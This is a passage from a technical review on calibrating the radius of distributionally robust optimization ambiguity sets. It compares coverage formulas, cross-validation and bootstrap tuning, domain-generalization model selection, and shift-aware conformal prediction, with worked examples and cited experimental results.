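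The choice of divergence matters little here. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 examples. The chi-square ball gives an interval of 3.6% to 6.4% for its true error, and the Burg ball gives 3.8% to 6.5%. Both balls keep the interval within the range of observed losses, but the textbook interval can extend outside it. For a classifier with two mistakes in 1,000 examples, the textbook interval would start below zero.

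Duchi and colleagues also cover users who want several averages to be right at once. Two averages need two degrees of freedom and ρ = 5.99, and five need ρ = 11.07, unless some of the averages determine others. Getting all the category probabilities right at once needs k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the coverage rule. The disagreement between the two views is therefore about how many numbers the user needs to know.

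These results assume independent observations. For data from a Markov chain, Duchi and colleagues show that the coverage also depends on how strongly successive losses are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 between losses one step apart and halves with each further step, the variance of the average is three times what it would be under independence. By their formula, the interval with ρ = 3.84 is then right only 74% of the time, and 95% coverage requires ρ = 11.5. The user has to estimate this correction or use their method of splitting the data into consecutive blocks and measuring how much the results vary between blocks.

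### When the data choose the decision

So far we have assumed that the decision was fixed before the data arrived. DRO chooses it afterwards, which brings back the optimizer's curse. The two ways to deal with this support different claims.

The confidence statement can be about the best achievable loss, meaning the expected loss of the decision one would choose with full knowledge of the distribution. Duchi and colleagues prove that the minimum worst-case loss, the number a DRO solver reports, is an upper confidence bound on this loss. If there is a single best decision, one degree of freedom is still enough. A one-sided 95% bound allows an even smaller ρ of 2.71, because only a true value above the bound counts as an error.

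Coverage can fall substantially if the condition of a single best decision fails. Suppose two decisions are equally good and their losses are independent. The solver reports the lower of their two upper bounds, so the reported bound is right only if both are. By Duchi and colleagues' formula for this case, coverage drops from 95% to about 90%. With ten such decisions, it drops to 60%.

The sample size needed to bring coverage close to its target can also be very large. Duchi and colleagues ran 1,250 simulations at each sample size, with a target coverage of 95%. The table gives the percentage of intervals that contained the best achievable loss. The third problem minimizes conditional value at risk.

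| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Newsvendor with several products | Tail risk, heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 30% | 29% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 93% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% | 67% |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | 94% |

Normal intervals computed from the same data had coverage above 85% in all three problems at every sample size. The theory guarantees exact coverage only as the sample size tends to infinity. On this evidence, a user with 100 observations and several products, or with heavy tails and fewer than 100,000 observations, should not expect ρ = 3.84 to give 95% coverage.

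Most users want a bound on the loss of the decision they picked, which can't be lower than the best achievable loss. The safe way to get one is to make the bound hold for every decision at once, which requires a larger radius. For each decision, the gap between true and average loss, measured in standard errors, is approximately a standard normal variable, and the gaps for two decisions are correlated to the same degree as their losses. To set the radius, Lam estimates these correlations from the data, works out the distribution of the largest squared gap over all decisions, and uses its 95% quantile in place of 3.84.

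The quantile needed to cover several decisions at once depends on how correlated their losses are. If the losses are perfectly correlated, it stays at 3.84. For ten decisions with independent losses it is 7.8, so the bound is 2.8 standard errors above the average instead of 1.96. The bound is 3.5 standard errors above the average for 100 such decisions and 5.5 for a million. If the decisions include every possible loss function on k categories, the largest squared gap follows the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The coverage rule is therefore right for a user who has no idea which loss will matter. The hospital that wants one set of patient distributions for both staffing and drug orders is close to that position, while a user with one known loss function is not.

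Lam tested the larger radius on the newsvendor problem with five demand levels, requiring the interval to be right for 20 order quantities at once. With sample sizes from 20 to 80, this happened 94.4% to 95.0% of the time with Lam's radius, compared with 86% to 87% with the radius based on one degree of freedom and 98% to 99% with the coverage rule. With continuous demand, the rates were 93% to 96% for Lam's radius and 82% to 85% for one degree of freedom.

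Lam's theorem assumes that the family of decisions stays fixed as the sample grows, and that the family is simple enough for a central limit theorem to hold over all its members together. It therefore gives no assurance for a machine learning model with more parameters than examples.

### The same idea for Wasserstein balls

The gains are much larger for Wasserstein balls, because the dimension problem means that covering the whole distribution requires such a large radius. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, adapt Owen's method by replacing reweighting with transport, so they measure how far one must move the data to make a parameter value fit.

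The mean is the simplest case. Sliding every point by the same amount moves the data least while giving it a mean of θ, so the distance is the gap between θ and the sample mean. For a single variable with standard deviation σ, the radius for 95% confidence is therefore 1.96σ/√n. In the example of a million observations from the 20-dimensional unit cube, a ball needs a radius of at least 0.57 to contain the true distribution, but a radius of 0.0016 is enough to contain some distribution with the true mean at 95% confidence.

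Their main application is linear regression, Y = β*ᵀX + e, with d predictors and squared loss. The radius comes from four steps.

1. Every distribution Q near the data has its own best coefficients, the β that minimizes expected squared error under Q. Call the collection of these best coefficients, over all Q in the ball, the plausible set.
2. A coefficient vector β is best under Q exactly when the errors it leaves are uncorrelated with the predictors, that is, when E_Q[(Y − βᵀX)X] = 0.
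3. The profile function R(β) is the smallest transport cost between the data and any Q that meets this condition. The plausible set therefore contains β exactly when the ball's radius is at least R(β).
4. The right radius is the 95% quantile of R(β*), the profile function at the true coefficients. This is the smallest radius at which the plausible set is a 95% confidence region for β*.

Blanchet and colleagues also show that the coefficients estimated by DRO always belong to the plausible set, so with 95% confidence the set contains both the estimate and the true coefficients. This does not by itself bound the fitted model's error on new data.

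### The link to square-root LASSO

The square-root LASSO is a regression method for problems with many predictors, most of which may be irrelevant. It minimizes

√(mean squared error) + λ‖β‖₁,

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Blanchet and colleagues prove that this is a DRO problem in disguise. Let the adversary move the predictors but not the responses, and let the cost of moving a data point be the square of the largest change in any one predictor. If the average cost may not exceed δ, then

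min over β of max over Q of E_Q[(Y − βᵀX)²] = min over β of (√MSE(β) + √δ·‖β‖₁)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data. The penalty weight λ is thus √δ, which is the Wasserstein radius in the report's notation, ε.

Suppose the adversary changes the predictors of example i by Δᵢ, with no single predictor changing by more than sᵢ. The prediction then changes by at most sᵢ‖β‖₁. The root-mean-square of these changes in prediction is at most √δ·‖β‖₁, so by the triangle inequality the root-mean-square error grows by no more than this. The adversary can achieve the full increase by moving each example in proportion to its existing error, with every predictor moved in the direction that increases that error.

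This turns the choice of λ, which people usually make by cross-validation, into a calculation. At the true coefficients, each predictor has a small chance correlation with the errors, roughly a standard normal variable divided by √n. The profile function measures how far the data must move to remove all d of these correlations. Blanchet and colleagues bound it using the largest of them, which gives the formula

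λ = π/(π − 2) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2d)/√n.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Dividing α by 2d allows for an error in either direction for each of the d predictors. The factor with π comes from assuming normally distributed errors. The formula also assumes that the user has scaled every predictor to a mean square of one. It is a large-sample result, though d may exceed n.

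If n = 1,000, d = 100 and α = 0.05, then α/2d is 0.00025, the normal quantile is 3.48, and dividing it by √1,000 gives 0.110. Multiplying by π/(π − 2), which is about 2.75, gives a λ of about 0.30, so the adversary may move the predictors by about 30% of their typical size. The formula does not require an estimate of how noisy the responses are, and λ grows slowly with the number of predictors. Raising d from 100 to 100,000 increases it by only 44%.

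The printed formula seems to give a larger value than its derivation requires. The theorem behind it bounds the squared radius by a multiple of π/(π − 2), so the radius should contain the square root of that factor, which is about 1.66. This gives λ = 0.18 rather than 0.30. The larger value is still safe, but it is not exact. Even 0.18 comes from an upper bound on the profile function, chosen because it does not depend on the unknown coefficients.

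In their experiments, Blanchet and colleagues found the quantile by simulation instead of using this formula. They generated data in which three of 300 or 600 predictors mattered and the noise had a variance of 100, which is the lowest expected error any model could achieve. The worst-case loss exceeded 100 in 96% to 98% of runs; the target was 95%. With 300 predictors and 350 examples, the average test error was 123, compared with 117 for cross-validation and 703 for ordinary least squares. With 10,000 examples, it was 106, compared with 113 for cross-validation. On real data from diabetes patients, with 64 predictors and 142 training examples, the test error was 0.60 for the calculated λ and 0.57 for cross-validation.

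The calculated radius gave predictions about as accurate as those from a tuned one, and it required one model fit instead of many. The simulated data satisfied the theory's assumption of a linear model with normal errors, which favours the calculation. The diabetes data may not have satisfied it, and there the tuned radius gave slightly better predictions.

### Guarantees at a finite sample size

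The profile method has the same weakness as empirical likelihood, in that most of its results hold only as the sample grows with the dimension fixed. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, makes this criticism and asks whether a radius of order 1/√n is also enough at a given sample size. Under suitable conditions it is, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, and for all models in the family at once,

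true expected loss ≤ worst-case loss over the ball + a remainder of order 1/n.

The remainder is small compared with the radius. The guarantee covers the model that DRO picks and does not need the n^(−1/d) radius required to cover the whole distribution.

For a single model whose loss has Lipschitz constant L (its steepest slope), a type-1 ball of radius ε adds ε·L to the average loss, provided the loss reaches that slope far from the data. Gao uses a concentration inequality to show that the model's true loss exceeds its average loss by more than L·√(τt/n) with probability at most e^(−t), where τ describes how spread out the data are. Setting ε = √(τt/n) therefore makes the worst-case loss over the ball at least as large as the true loss with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). The exponent of n does not depend on the dimension of the data, because the argument compares only losses.

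To cover a whole family of models, Gao adds to t the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the family closely. For p parameters, this logarithm is about p·log n, so the radius is of order √(p/n) up to a logarithmic factor. A finer argument removes some or all of the dependence on p in certain problems.

For type-1 balls, Gao's result requires the data to have tails about as light as those of a normal distribution, which is always true of bounded data. The loss must have a limited slope and, for the simplest form of the result, must reach that slope far from the data. Type-2 balls need a stronger condition on the data and a loss whose gradient changes smoothly. In both cases, the family of models must not be too complex.

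For data again in the 20-dimensional unit cube, with a million observations and 95% confidence, Gao's constants give a radius of 0.011 for one fixed model. For a family with 20 parameters that range over a set of diameter one, they give about 0.11, compared with the 0.57 or more needed to cover the distribution. With 100 million observations, the radius for the family falls to 0.012, while the radius for covering the distribution stays above 0.4.

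The result is more useful as a justification for the 1/√n rate than as a way of computing ε. The user has to know or bound τ, which for unbounded data means assuming something about the tails. The constants are also conservative, so the actual confidence is at least 95% but may be well above it.

### Radii that shrink to nothing

All of these radii go to zero as data accumulate. With ρ = 3.84/n, the classifier with 5% error has a worst-case error of about 6.4% at n = 1,000 and 5.04% at n = 1,000,000. The LASSO penalty in the example falls from 0.30 to just under 0.01 over the same range. A radius that shrinks to zero is appropriate if sampling error is the only concern.

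But suppose the classifier is used at a site where the cases it gets wrong are twice as common, so its error is 10%. This shift has size 0.053 in chi-square divergence. The ball for a million examples has a radius of 0.0000038, about 14,000 times too small to contain it. A ball calibrated on 73 examples would have been just large enough, but only by accident. A firm that kept collecting data from the original site would lose this protection while its reported bound became tighter. The 5.04% figure would still be a correct 95% bound for the distribution that produced the data.

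Refining the calibration cannot fix this. In their 2024 review of DRO and robust statistics, Blanchet and colleagues write that when the shift is unknown, the choice of both the set's size and its shape depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk and is "not purely a statistical problem".

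## The view that the radius should be tuned on held-out data

Many practitioners choose the radius without a formula. They try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, as they would for any other hyperparameter. They have reason to avoid the formulas, which tend to contain unknown constants and produce radii that are too large. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, report both problems with the radius formula they derive and use cross-validation instead.

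Another reason to tune the radius is that the user wants a low loss, and held-out data estimate the loss directly. Coverage is only loosely related to the loss. In Guo's inventory simulations, sets that contained the true distribution more often did not lead to better orders.

### Three procedures

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe three ways to tune a Wasserstein radius, each starting from a list of candidate values. Their list has 28 values, from 0 to 0.9.

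The holdout method splits the data once, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. For each candidate radius, the user solves the DRO problem on the training part and computes the average loss of the resulting decision on the validation part. The user then keeps the decision with the lowest validation loss.

In k-fold cross-validation, the user divides the data into k equal parts and runs the holdout method k times, validating on a different part each time. The user then averages the k resulting radii and solves the DRO problem once more on all the data. Kannan and colleagues instead pick the single radius with the lowest average validation loss across the folds. With five folds, each radius suits a dataset only 80% as large as the full one. If the best radius is proportional to 1/√n, the tuned radius is about 12% too large, which rarely matters.

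The bootstrap rule has a different goal. It looks for the smallest radius whose promised bound holds often enough:

1. Draw n observations with replacement from the n available. About a third of the original observations will be missing from this resample, and these form the validation set.
2. For each candidate radius, solve the DRO problem on the resample. Record the worst-case loss, which is the promised bound, and estimate the decision's actual loss on the validation set.
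3. Repeat this for 50 resamples.
4. For a 90% target, choose the smallest radius at which the bound was at least as high as the estimated loss in 45 of the 50 resamples. Then solve the problem with this radius on the original data.

This has the same aim as the calibration view, but it uses simulation and does not depend on unknown constants. It takes a lot of computation, though. With 28 candidate radii, holdout requires 28 optimizations, five-fold cross-validation about 140, and the bootstrap about 1,400. That many optimizations are practical for a small linear program but not for a large neural network.

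### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested these procedures on a simulated market with ten assets, where assets with higher expected returns also carry more risk. The investor minimizes the expected loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst 20% of outcomes (the CVaR). They knew the simulation's true distribution, so they could compute any portfolio's true performance and find the best radius for each dataset. They averaged all results over 200 simulated datasets.

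As the radius grew from zero, true performance first improved and then got worse. (At very large radii, the investor splits the money equally among the ten assets, regardless of the data.) Performance peaked near the radius at which the promised bound began to hold in nearly every run. The researchers saw this in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically.

Robust portfolios with a radius tuned by holdout tended to do better than those from ordinary optimization. Five-fold cross-validation improved performance slightly more, and its bounds were valid much more often. One probable reason is that a single holdout split is very noisy here. With 30 observations, the validation set has six, and the worst 20% of six is roughly one observation. The chosen radius can then depend on which bad year lands in the validation set, whereas cross-validation averages the radii chosen on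 five splits.

A radius tuned for performance may still give unreliable bounds. The bootstrap rule overcorrected, and its bounds held noticeably more often than the targets of 75% and 90%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suspect this is because the resamples are not independent of one another. They also tried adding a constant, chosen by a similar bootstrap, to the training loss of the ordinary portfolio, and this came closer to the targets.

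The best possible radius and the radii from all three procedures shrank at a rate of about 1/√n, much faster than the coverage formula's rate of n^(−1/10) for ten assets.

In a second experiment, they used a ball to bound the probability that a given portfolio would beat the three riskiest assets all at once. The tuned radii shrank even faster. They conjecture that, because there is no decision to optimize, the radius has to allow for noise but not for the optimizer's curse.

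Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, made a similar comparison for quantile regression, which predicts, for instance, the level that demand will stay below 90% of the time. For sample sizes n from 10 to 10,000, they computed the radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation, the radius with the lowest true loss, and the smallest radius whose bound was valid in at least 95% of 100 trials. All three fell at a rate of about 1/√n, even with 30 predictors. This suggests that the cross-validated radius stays within a roughly constant factor of the best radius as the sample grows, though the two need not be equal.

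Their results also show that a method can have a lower held-out loss but less accurate estimates. In one simulation with 200 observations, the true 90th percentile of the noise was 6.41. The robust method estimated it at 7.73 on average, and a regression with the same penalty on the slopes but no other adjustment estimated it at 6.12. The robust method still had the lower test loss, because the loss for the 90th percentile weights a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. A radius tuned on loss therefore depends on how the loss weights the two kinds of error as well as on how uncertain the distribution is.

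### When tuning does worse than no robustness

Kannan and colleagues found a case where a tuned radius was harmful. They studied decisions that depend on a context, such as a portfolio chosen after seeing current economic indicators. They predicted the returns by regression and put a ball around the predicted distribution. Tuning is difficult in this setting because the user rarely has several past observations with exactly today's context to use as validation data for the relevant distribution.

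They propose three rules. The first ignores context when tuning the radius. The second uses the regression but tunes one radius for all contexts. The third tunes a separate radius for each context, using a second regression on the validation fold to simulate outcomes in that context.

They compared the rules on ten simulated assets, with 50 datasets and 20 contexts per setting. Robust portfolios beat non-robust ones in almost every setting. The exception was when data were plentiful and returns depended on the squares of the indicators, which made the linear regression badly wrong. There the second rule chose a radius that gave worse portfolios than a radius of zero, while the third rule did better. The second rule probably did badly because it scores a portfolio chosen for one context on validation outcomes from many contexts, and so tunes the radius for a distribution other than the one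 that generates the portfolio's returns.

### What the average leaves out

Holdout and cross-validation usually select the radius with the best average result. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) object to this criterion in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, where they show that a little robustness changes the average less than it changes other aspects of performance.

For example, suppose a firm operating at scale x has an expected profit of x − x²/2 and a profit variance of x². Expected profit is highest at x = 1, where it is 0.5. Reducing the scale to 0.9 lowers expected profit by 1%, to 0.495, and lowers the variance by 19%. A small reduction in scale has this effect because the expected profit curve is flat at x = 1, while the variance curve is steep there.

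Gotoh and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the reward is a smooth, strictly concave function of the decision. They use a version of DRO in which the adversary pays for distance instead of facing a fixed limit:

max over x of min over Q of { E_Q[reward(x)] + (1/δ) D(Q, P̂) }.

A larger δ makes distance cheaper, and δ = 0 is ordinary optimization. For KL divergence and small δ, the adversary moves to a distance of about δ²V/2, where V is the variance of the reward, so tuning δ amounts to tuning the radius. With plenty of data, the effects on the reward for new observations are

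change in mean ≈ −½Kδ² and change in variance ≈ −2Kδ,

where K is a positive constant that depends on the problem. Each unit of variance removed costs about δ/4 units of mean reward, which is very little when δ is small. With limited data the mean also has a term of order δ/n, which can be positive or negative. This is why robust decisions sometimes have a better average than ordinary ones, but the effect disappears as n grows.

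They give two examples with real data. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, the average log-likelihood was best at δ = 0.2, where it was 1.1% better than without robustness and its variance was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the average was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower. In the second example, an investor chooses among ten industry portfolios using 50 months of returns. No amount of robustness improved average utility, so tuning for the best average gives δ = 0, although δ = 3 would have reduced the variance by 42% while lowering expected utility by only 0.07%.

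| How the investor chooses δ | Value of δ |
|---|---|
| Best average utility | 0 |
| Judgment, from the trade-off between mean and variance | 2 to 5 |
| 90% coverage of the true distribution | 55 |
| 95% coverage | 58 |
| 99% coverage | 63 |

The coverage rule and the usual tuning rule thus give radii on opposite sides of the range that Gotoh and colleagues consider reasonable. Raising the coverage rule's confidence level from 90% to 99% barely changes the radius it gives, so none of the usual levels would bring the radius into that range.

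They recommend estimating the whole trade-off with a bootstrap. For each δ, the user solves the problem on many resamples, evaluates the decisions on the original data, and plots the mean reward against the variance. A sensible δ lies just before the point where reducing the variance further starts to lower the mean reward substantially. In the portfolio example, they drew this curve from returns up to June 1972 and tested the portfolios on three later periods of 50 months. In each period, a higher δ lowered both the mean and the variance, as it had on the curve. The portfolios with δ chosen for coverage had a low variance but a substantially lower expected utility.

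The harm from the worst small reweighting is proportional to the standard deviation, so a 42% lower variance means about 24% less harm. To choose a point on the curve, the user must still decide how much average reward this protection is worth. That requires some idea of how large a shift to expect, which tuning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Learning the radius from decisions

One can train a model to choose a radius for each decision instead of tuning one radius for all of them. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) does this for a daily portfolio of 20 US stocks. One neural network predicts the distribution of the next day's returns, and a second predicts a Wasserstein radius from market conditions. Guo trains the radius network to match the 90th percentile of the forecast errors, then adjusts it to reduce the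 resulting portfolios' losses, with a small penalty on large radii.

The data run from January 2018 to June 2026, and Guo split them chronologically, with the last 515 days for testing. The learned radius earned 26.3% a year, while a single fixed radius, tuned on the validation period and used with the same forecasts, earned 27.5%. The learned radius was 31% smaller on average, and tail losses were nearly the same. Using the forecasts without robustness lost 25% a year, so having a radius mattered much more than whether it was fixed or learned.

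Training on decision losses contributed almost nothing, since the return without it was 26.2%. When Guo instead left out the training on forecast errors, the radius collapsed and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. The useful part was therefore learning how large the forecast errors tend to be, a statistical target much like those of the earlier views. But the learned radius covered only 76% of the errors, not 90%. These results come from one group of stocks over about two years, too little data to rank two methods whose returns differ by 1.2 percentage points.

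### A random split contains no shift

Most of the experiments above draw their validation data from the same distribution as the training data, so the tuned radius allows for sampling error but not for distribution shift.

Models A and B from the earlier example have mean losses of 0.30 and 0.33 and standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.20. DRO selects B at any chi-square radius above 0.01. On a random held-out sample, A will usually have the lower average loss, and tuning will then select a radius below 0.01. If the two models' losses are independent, A's expected lead reaches two standard errors with about 1,300 held-out examples. A larger sample makes tuning more likely to choose A, even though A's expected loss is 0.40 and B's is 0.37 under the worst shift of size 0.04 for each model.

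A random split can also test how a model would do if the mix of cases changed, if it is scored by, for example, the loss on the worst group of examples or the average loss over the worst 10%. But the user then has to choose the groups or the percentage, and a random split still contains no cases of a kind missing from the training data.

The alternative is to hold out data from a different distribution, such as all the data from one hospital in a network or the latest year of a retailer's data. In the hospital example, the user trains one model per hospital for each candidate radius, using the data from all the other hospitals, and measures the model's loss on the omitted one. The user then picks the radius with the lowest average loss across the omitted hospitals and retrains on all the data with that radius. More patients per hospital will not drive this radius to zero, because the differences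 between hospitals remain.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states that this procedure assumes the training domains and the future one come from the same population of domains. Each domain is effectively one data point, so a network of four hospitals has only four observations of what a new hospital can be like, even if it has a million patients. Even if a fifth hospital comes from the same population, it has a one in five chance of being the hardest of the five.

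The procedure can also fail completely if the future shift is unlike the omitted ones. Suppose a scanner leaves a mark on its images that agrees with the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases at one hospital and 80% at another, while the anatomy gives the correct diagnosis in 75% of cases at every hospital. Whichever hospital the user leaves out, a model that relies on the mark is more accurate than one that relies on the anatomy, with an average accuracy of 85%. At a third hospital, where the mark agrees with the diagnosis in only 10% of cases, the first model's accuracy is 10% and the second's is still 75%.

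Splitting by time has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tuned the radius for their power-cut model on the preceding 12 months, which works if the next change in the grid resembles the last one. If a bank tunes a radius on calm years, it will probably be too small in a crisis.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote their paper because results in domain generalization, the study of models trained on several domains for use in a new one, had become hard to compare. Many papers used different rules for choosing settings, and some did not state their rule, so readers could not exclude the possibility that the researchers had used the test data. They built a set of benchmarks called DomainBed that compares three rules:

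| Selection rule | Validation data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Random part of each training domain | The new domain is similar to the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn | All domains come from one population |
| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Part of the new domain | The user has labelled data from the new domain |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three rules for choosing settings. Each algorithm got 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain, and the whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained neural networks. With this equal treatment, ordinary training did about as well as the best published methods. Most relevant to the radius, the paper argues that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard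 as fitting the model, and needs its own assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. It concludes that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. By this standard, DRO with a chi-square ball is not a complete method until someone adds a rule for choosing ρ.

Later work confirmed that the choice of selection rule matters but did not settle which rule to use. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a large gap between the results of selecting models on the test domain and on the training domains. Versions of a model that scored well on validation data from the training domains often did poorly on the test domain. The paper suggests that this happens because, as in the scanner example, the validation data also contains the misleading correlation.

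*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a similar problem when the mix of groups changes. It cites experiments by Idrissi and colleagues in which choosing models by average validation accuracy gave much worse results than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so the paper counts it as oracle selection for methods meant to work without them. This applies directly to divergence balls, which are attractive mainly because they protect groups nobody has labelled. If a researcher tunes ρ on worst-group accuracy, that protection depends partly on labels. The paper uses training-domain validation to avoid leaking test information, but says this is probably not the best rule and calls better selection an open problem.

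### Tuning by hand in deep learning

In deep learning, researchers usually choose such settings by grid search, training a model for every combination of values from a short list. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows how much the results can depend on this choice. It introduced a widely used form of group DRO for neural networks, in which the adversary may choose any mix of a few labelled groups. This ambiguity set has no radius, but the method has other settings that matter just as much.

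In one of its test problems, Waterbirds, the model classifies the bird in a photo as a waterbird or a landbird. Waterbirds on land backgrounds are rare, and models tend to get them wrong. With standard settings, group DRO had 76.9% accuracy on the worst group. Raising the weight on a norm penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 increased this to 84.6%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, a penalty weight of 0.1 increased worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%.

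The penalty matters because large networks can fit every training example almost perfectly. If all training losses are zero, every reweighting of them is zero as well, and the adversary has nothing to work with. The same is true of any chi-square or KL ball: with V = 0, the term √(ρV) vanishes for every ρ. Tuning the radius is then pointless until something else, such as a penalty or a shorter training run, stops the network from fitting the data perfectly. (In a Wasserstein ball the adversary can still move the examples.)

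A second setting, the size adjustment, allows for the larger gap between training and test performance in small groups. On Waterbirds, even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. The method adds C/√n_g to the training loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group, before the adversary picks the worst one. With C = 2, a group of 100 examples gets an extra 0.2 and a group of 10,000 gets 0.02. This term has the same form as the allowance for sampling error in the earlier views, but here C is whichever of several trial values gives the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. That value was 2 on Waterbirds, where the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the small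 groups did better but the large ones did worse.

This is a legitimate way to tune for a known set of groups, because the validation data contain the same groups as the test data and the claim is only that the model does well on each of them. Tuning this way gives no reason to expect C = 2 to be right for a group that nobody labelled, or for photos from another source.

### Tuning on the test shift

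Some researchers tune the radius directly on the shifted test set. They train models at several radii, evaluate each one on that set and publish the best result. For two reasons, this overstates what the method can do.

The smaller problem is the optimizer's curse. The best of many scores on one test set is partly due to luck, and a larger test set reduces this bias.

Even with a larger test set, the researcher has still used information that a user facing an unseen shift will not have. In the scanner example, someone with labelled data from the third hospital would choose the model that uses the anatomy and correctly report its accuracy as 75%. But a user with data from only the first two hospitals would have chosen the other model and got 10%. The 75% result shows that some setting works at the third hospital, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found that setting in advance.

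Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results as an interim step for methods that have no selection rule yet, if researchers label the results as oracle results and limit access to the test domain. In DomainBed, each algorithm may query the test domain only 20 times, once for each combination of settings, and may not use it to decide when to stop training. Even with these limits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. Comparing an oracle result with a baseline tuned without the oracle is also unfair.

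The shifts used to tune the radius should differ from those used to report performance. With data from five hospitals, a researcher can set one aside, choose the radius by leaving out each of the other four in turn, retrain on all four, and evaluate the final model once on the fifth. This tests the whole procedure at only one new hospital, so it is better to repeat it with each of the five as the final test.

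## The view that the radius should measure the shift to be expected

A user who tunes the radius by holding out whole hospitals already uses past shifts to predict future ones, but only through the losses those shifts cause. The user can also measure the shifts directly. On this view, the radius is a forecast of how far the data seen in deployment will lie from the training data, and the user should estimate it from evidence. If the distribution of a hospital's patients changes from one year to the next by a chi-square divergence of about 0.03, a radius slightly above 0.03 is sensible, but a radius of 3 is too large.

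The most developed attempt is *Robust Validation* by Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020). They leave the trained model unchanged and make its uncertainty estimates robust. One reason they give is that models trained to be robust are often conservative and may still do badly under natural shifts.

### Prediction sets under a shift

They start from conformal prediction, which turns a model's single answer into a set of answers. A score measures how badly a label fits an input, and the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the 95% quantile of n held-out scores (with a small correction for finite n). If 95% of a house-price model's held-out errors are below $40,000, the set is the predicted price plus or minus $40,000. As long as new houses come from the same population as the held-out ones, the set contains the true price at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a bad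 model, though its sets are wide.

If large errors become more common after a shift, coverage falls. The formula for a classifier's worst-case error applies here too, with a missed label as the mistake. If β is the share of scores at or below the threshold, lowering this share to z takes a chi-square divergence of at least

(β − z)²/(β(1 − β)).

Over a ball of radius ρ, the worst-case coverage is therefore

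g_ρ(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if the formula goes negative. For ρ = 0.01, β has to be 0.968 to keep the worst case at 95%, so the user replaces the 95% quantile of the held-out scores with the 96.8% quantile. A radius of 0.1 calls for the 98.6% quantile. A radius of 1 calls for the 99.8% quantile, which takes more than 400 held-out examples to estimate with a guarantee. The number of features makes no difference, and neither does the shape of the score distribution. (Cauchois and colleagues print 2ρ where the formula above has ρ. That fits the halved definition of chi-square, under which a radius of 0.01 calls for the 97.3% quantile.)

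Cauchois and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage when the shift is larger than the user allowed for. If the sets allow for a divergence of ρ and the true divergence between new and old scores is ρ*, coverage is at least g_ρ*(β), up to an error of order 1/n, where β is the quantile level chosen for ρ. The table gives this bound for large n and a target of 95%.

| True shift ρ* | Standard set | Set built for ρ = 0.01 | Set built for ρ = 0.1 |
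|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 92.8% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 79.1% | 87.1% |

If the true shift is ten times the radius, coverage is still at least 91.2% for a radius of 0.01 and 87.1% for a radius of 0.1. If the shift is three times the radius, coverage falls by at most about 1.3 percentage points for a radius of 0.01 and 2.7 for a radius of 0.1. This helps the case for measuring the shift, because even a rough estimate would be useful.

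### Finding the radius in the held-out data

The harder problem is to get an estimate before the shift has happened. Cauchois and colleagues look for it inside the data they already have. Suppose the population is a mixture of several groups. If the prediction sets cover 95% of the labels in each group, they will still do so when the mixture changes. Nobody may have labelled the groups, so the procedure searches for slices of the data where coverage is poor:

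1. Choose the smallest share δ of the data that a slice may hold, such as one third.
2. Pick a random direction in feature space. A direction is a weighted sum of the features, for example age plus half of blood pressure, and it ranks all the examples.
3. Consider every run of consecutive examples in this ranking that holds at least a share δ of the data. Find the one where the prediction sets miss the most labels.
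4. Do the same for many other directions. In one simulation there were 5,000.
5. Raise the threshold until, for 95% of the directions, even the worst slice has 95% coverage.
6. Report the largest ρ whose worst-case quantile is no higher than this threshold.

A faster version regresses the scores on the features in one half of the held-out data to find a single direction, then sets the threshold on the other half. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this version finds the worst direction under strong conditions, which hold, for instance, when the features are normally distributed and the noise grows along one direction.

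For example, a hospital with 3,000 held-out patients might find that the standard sets cover 95% of all patients but only 90% of the oldest third, the worst slice. The hospital raises the threshold until the sets cover 95% of the oldest third, and they then cover 98% of patients overall. The radius is 0.03²/(0.98 × 0.02), or about 0.046.

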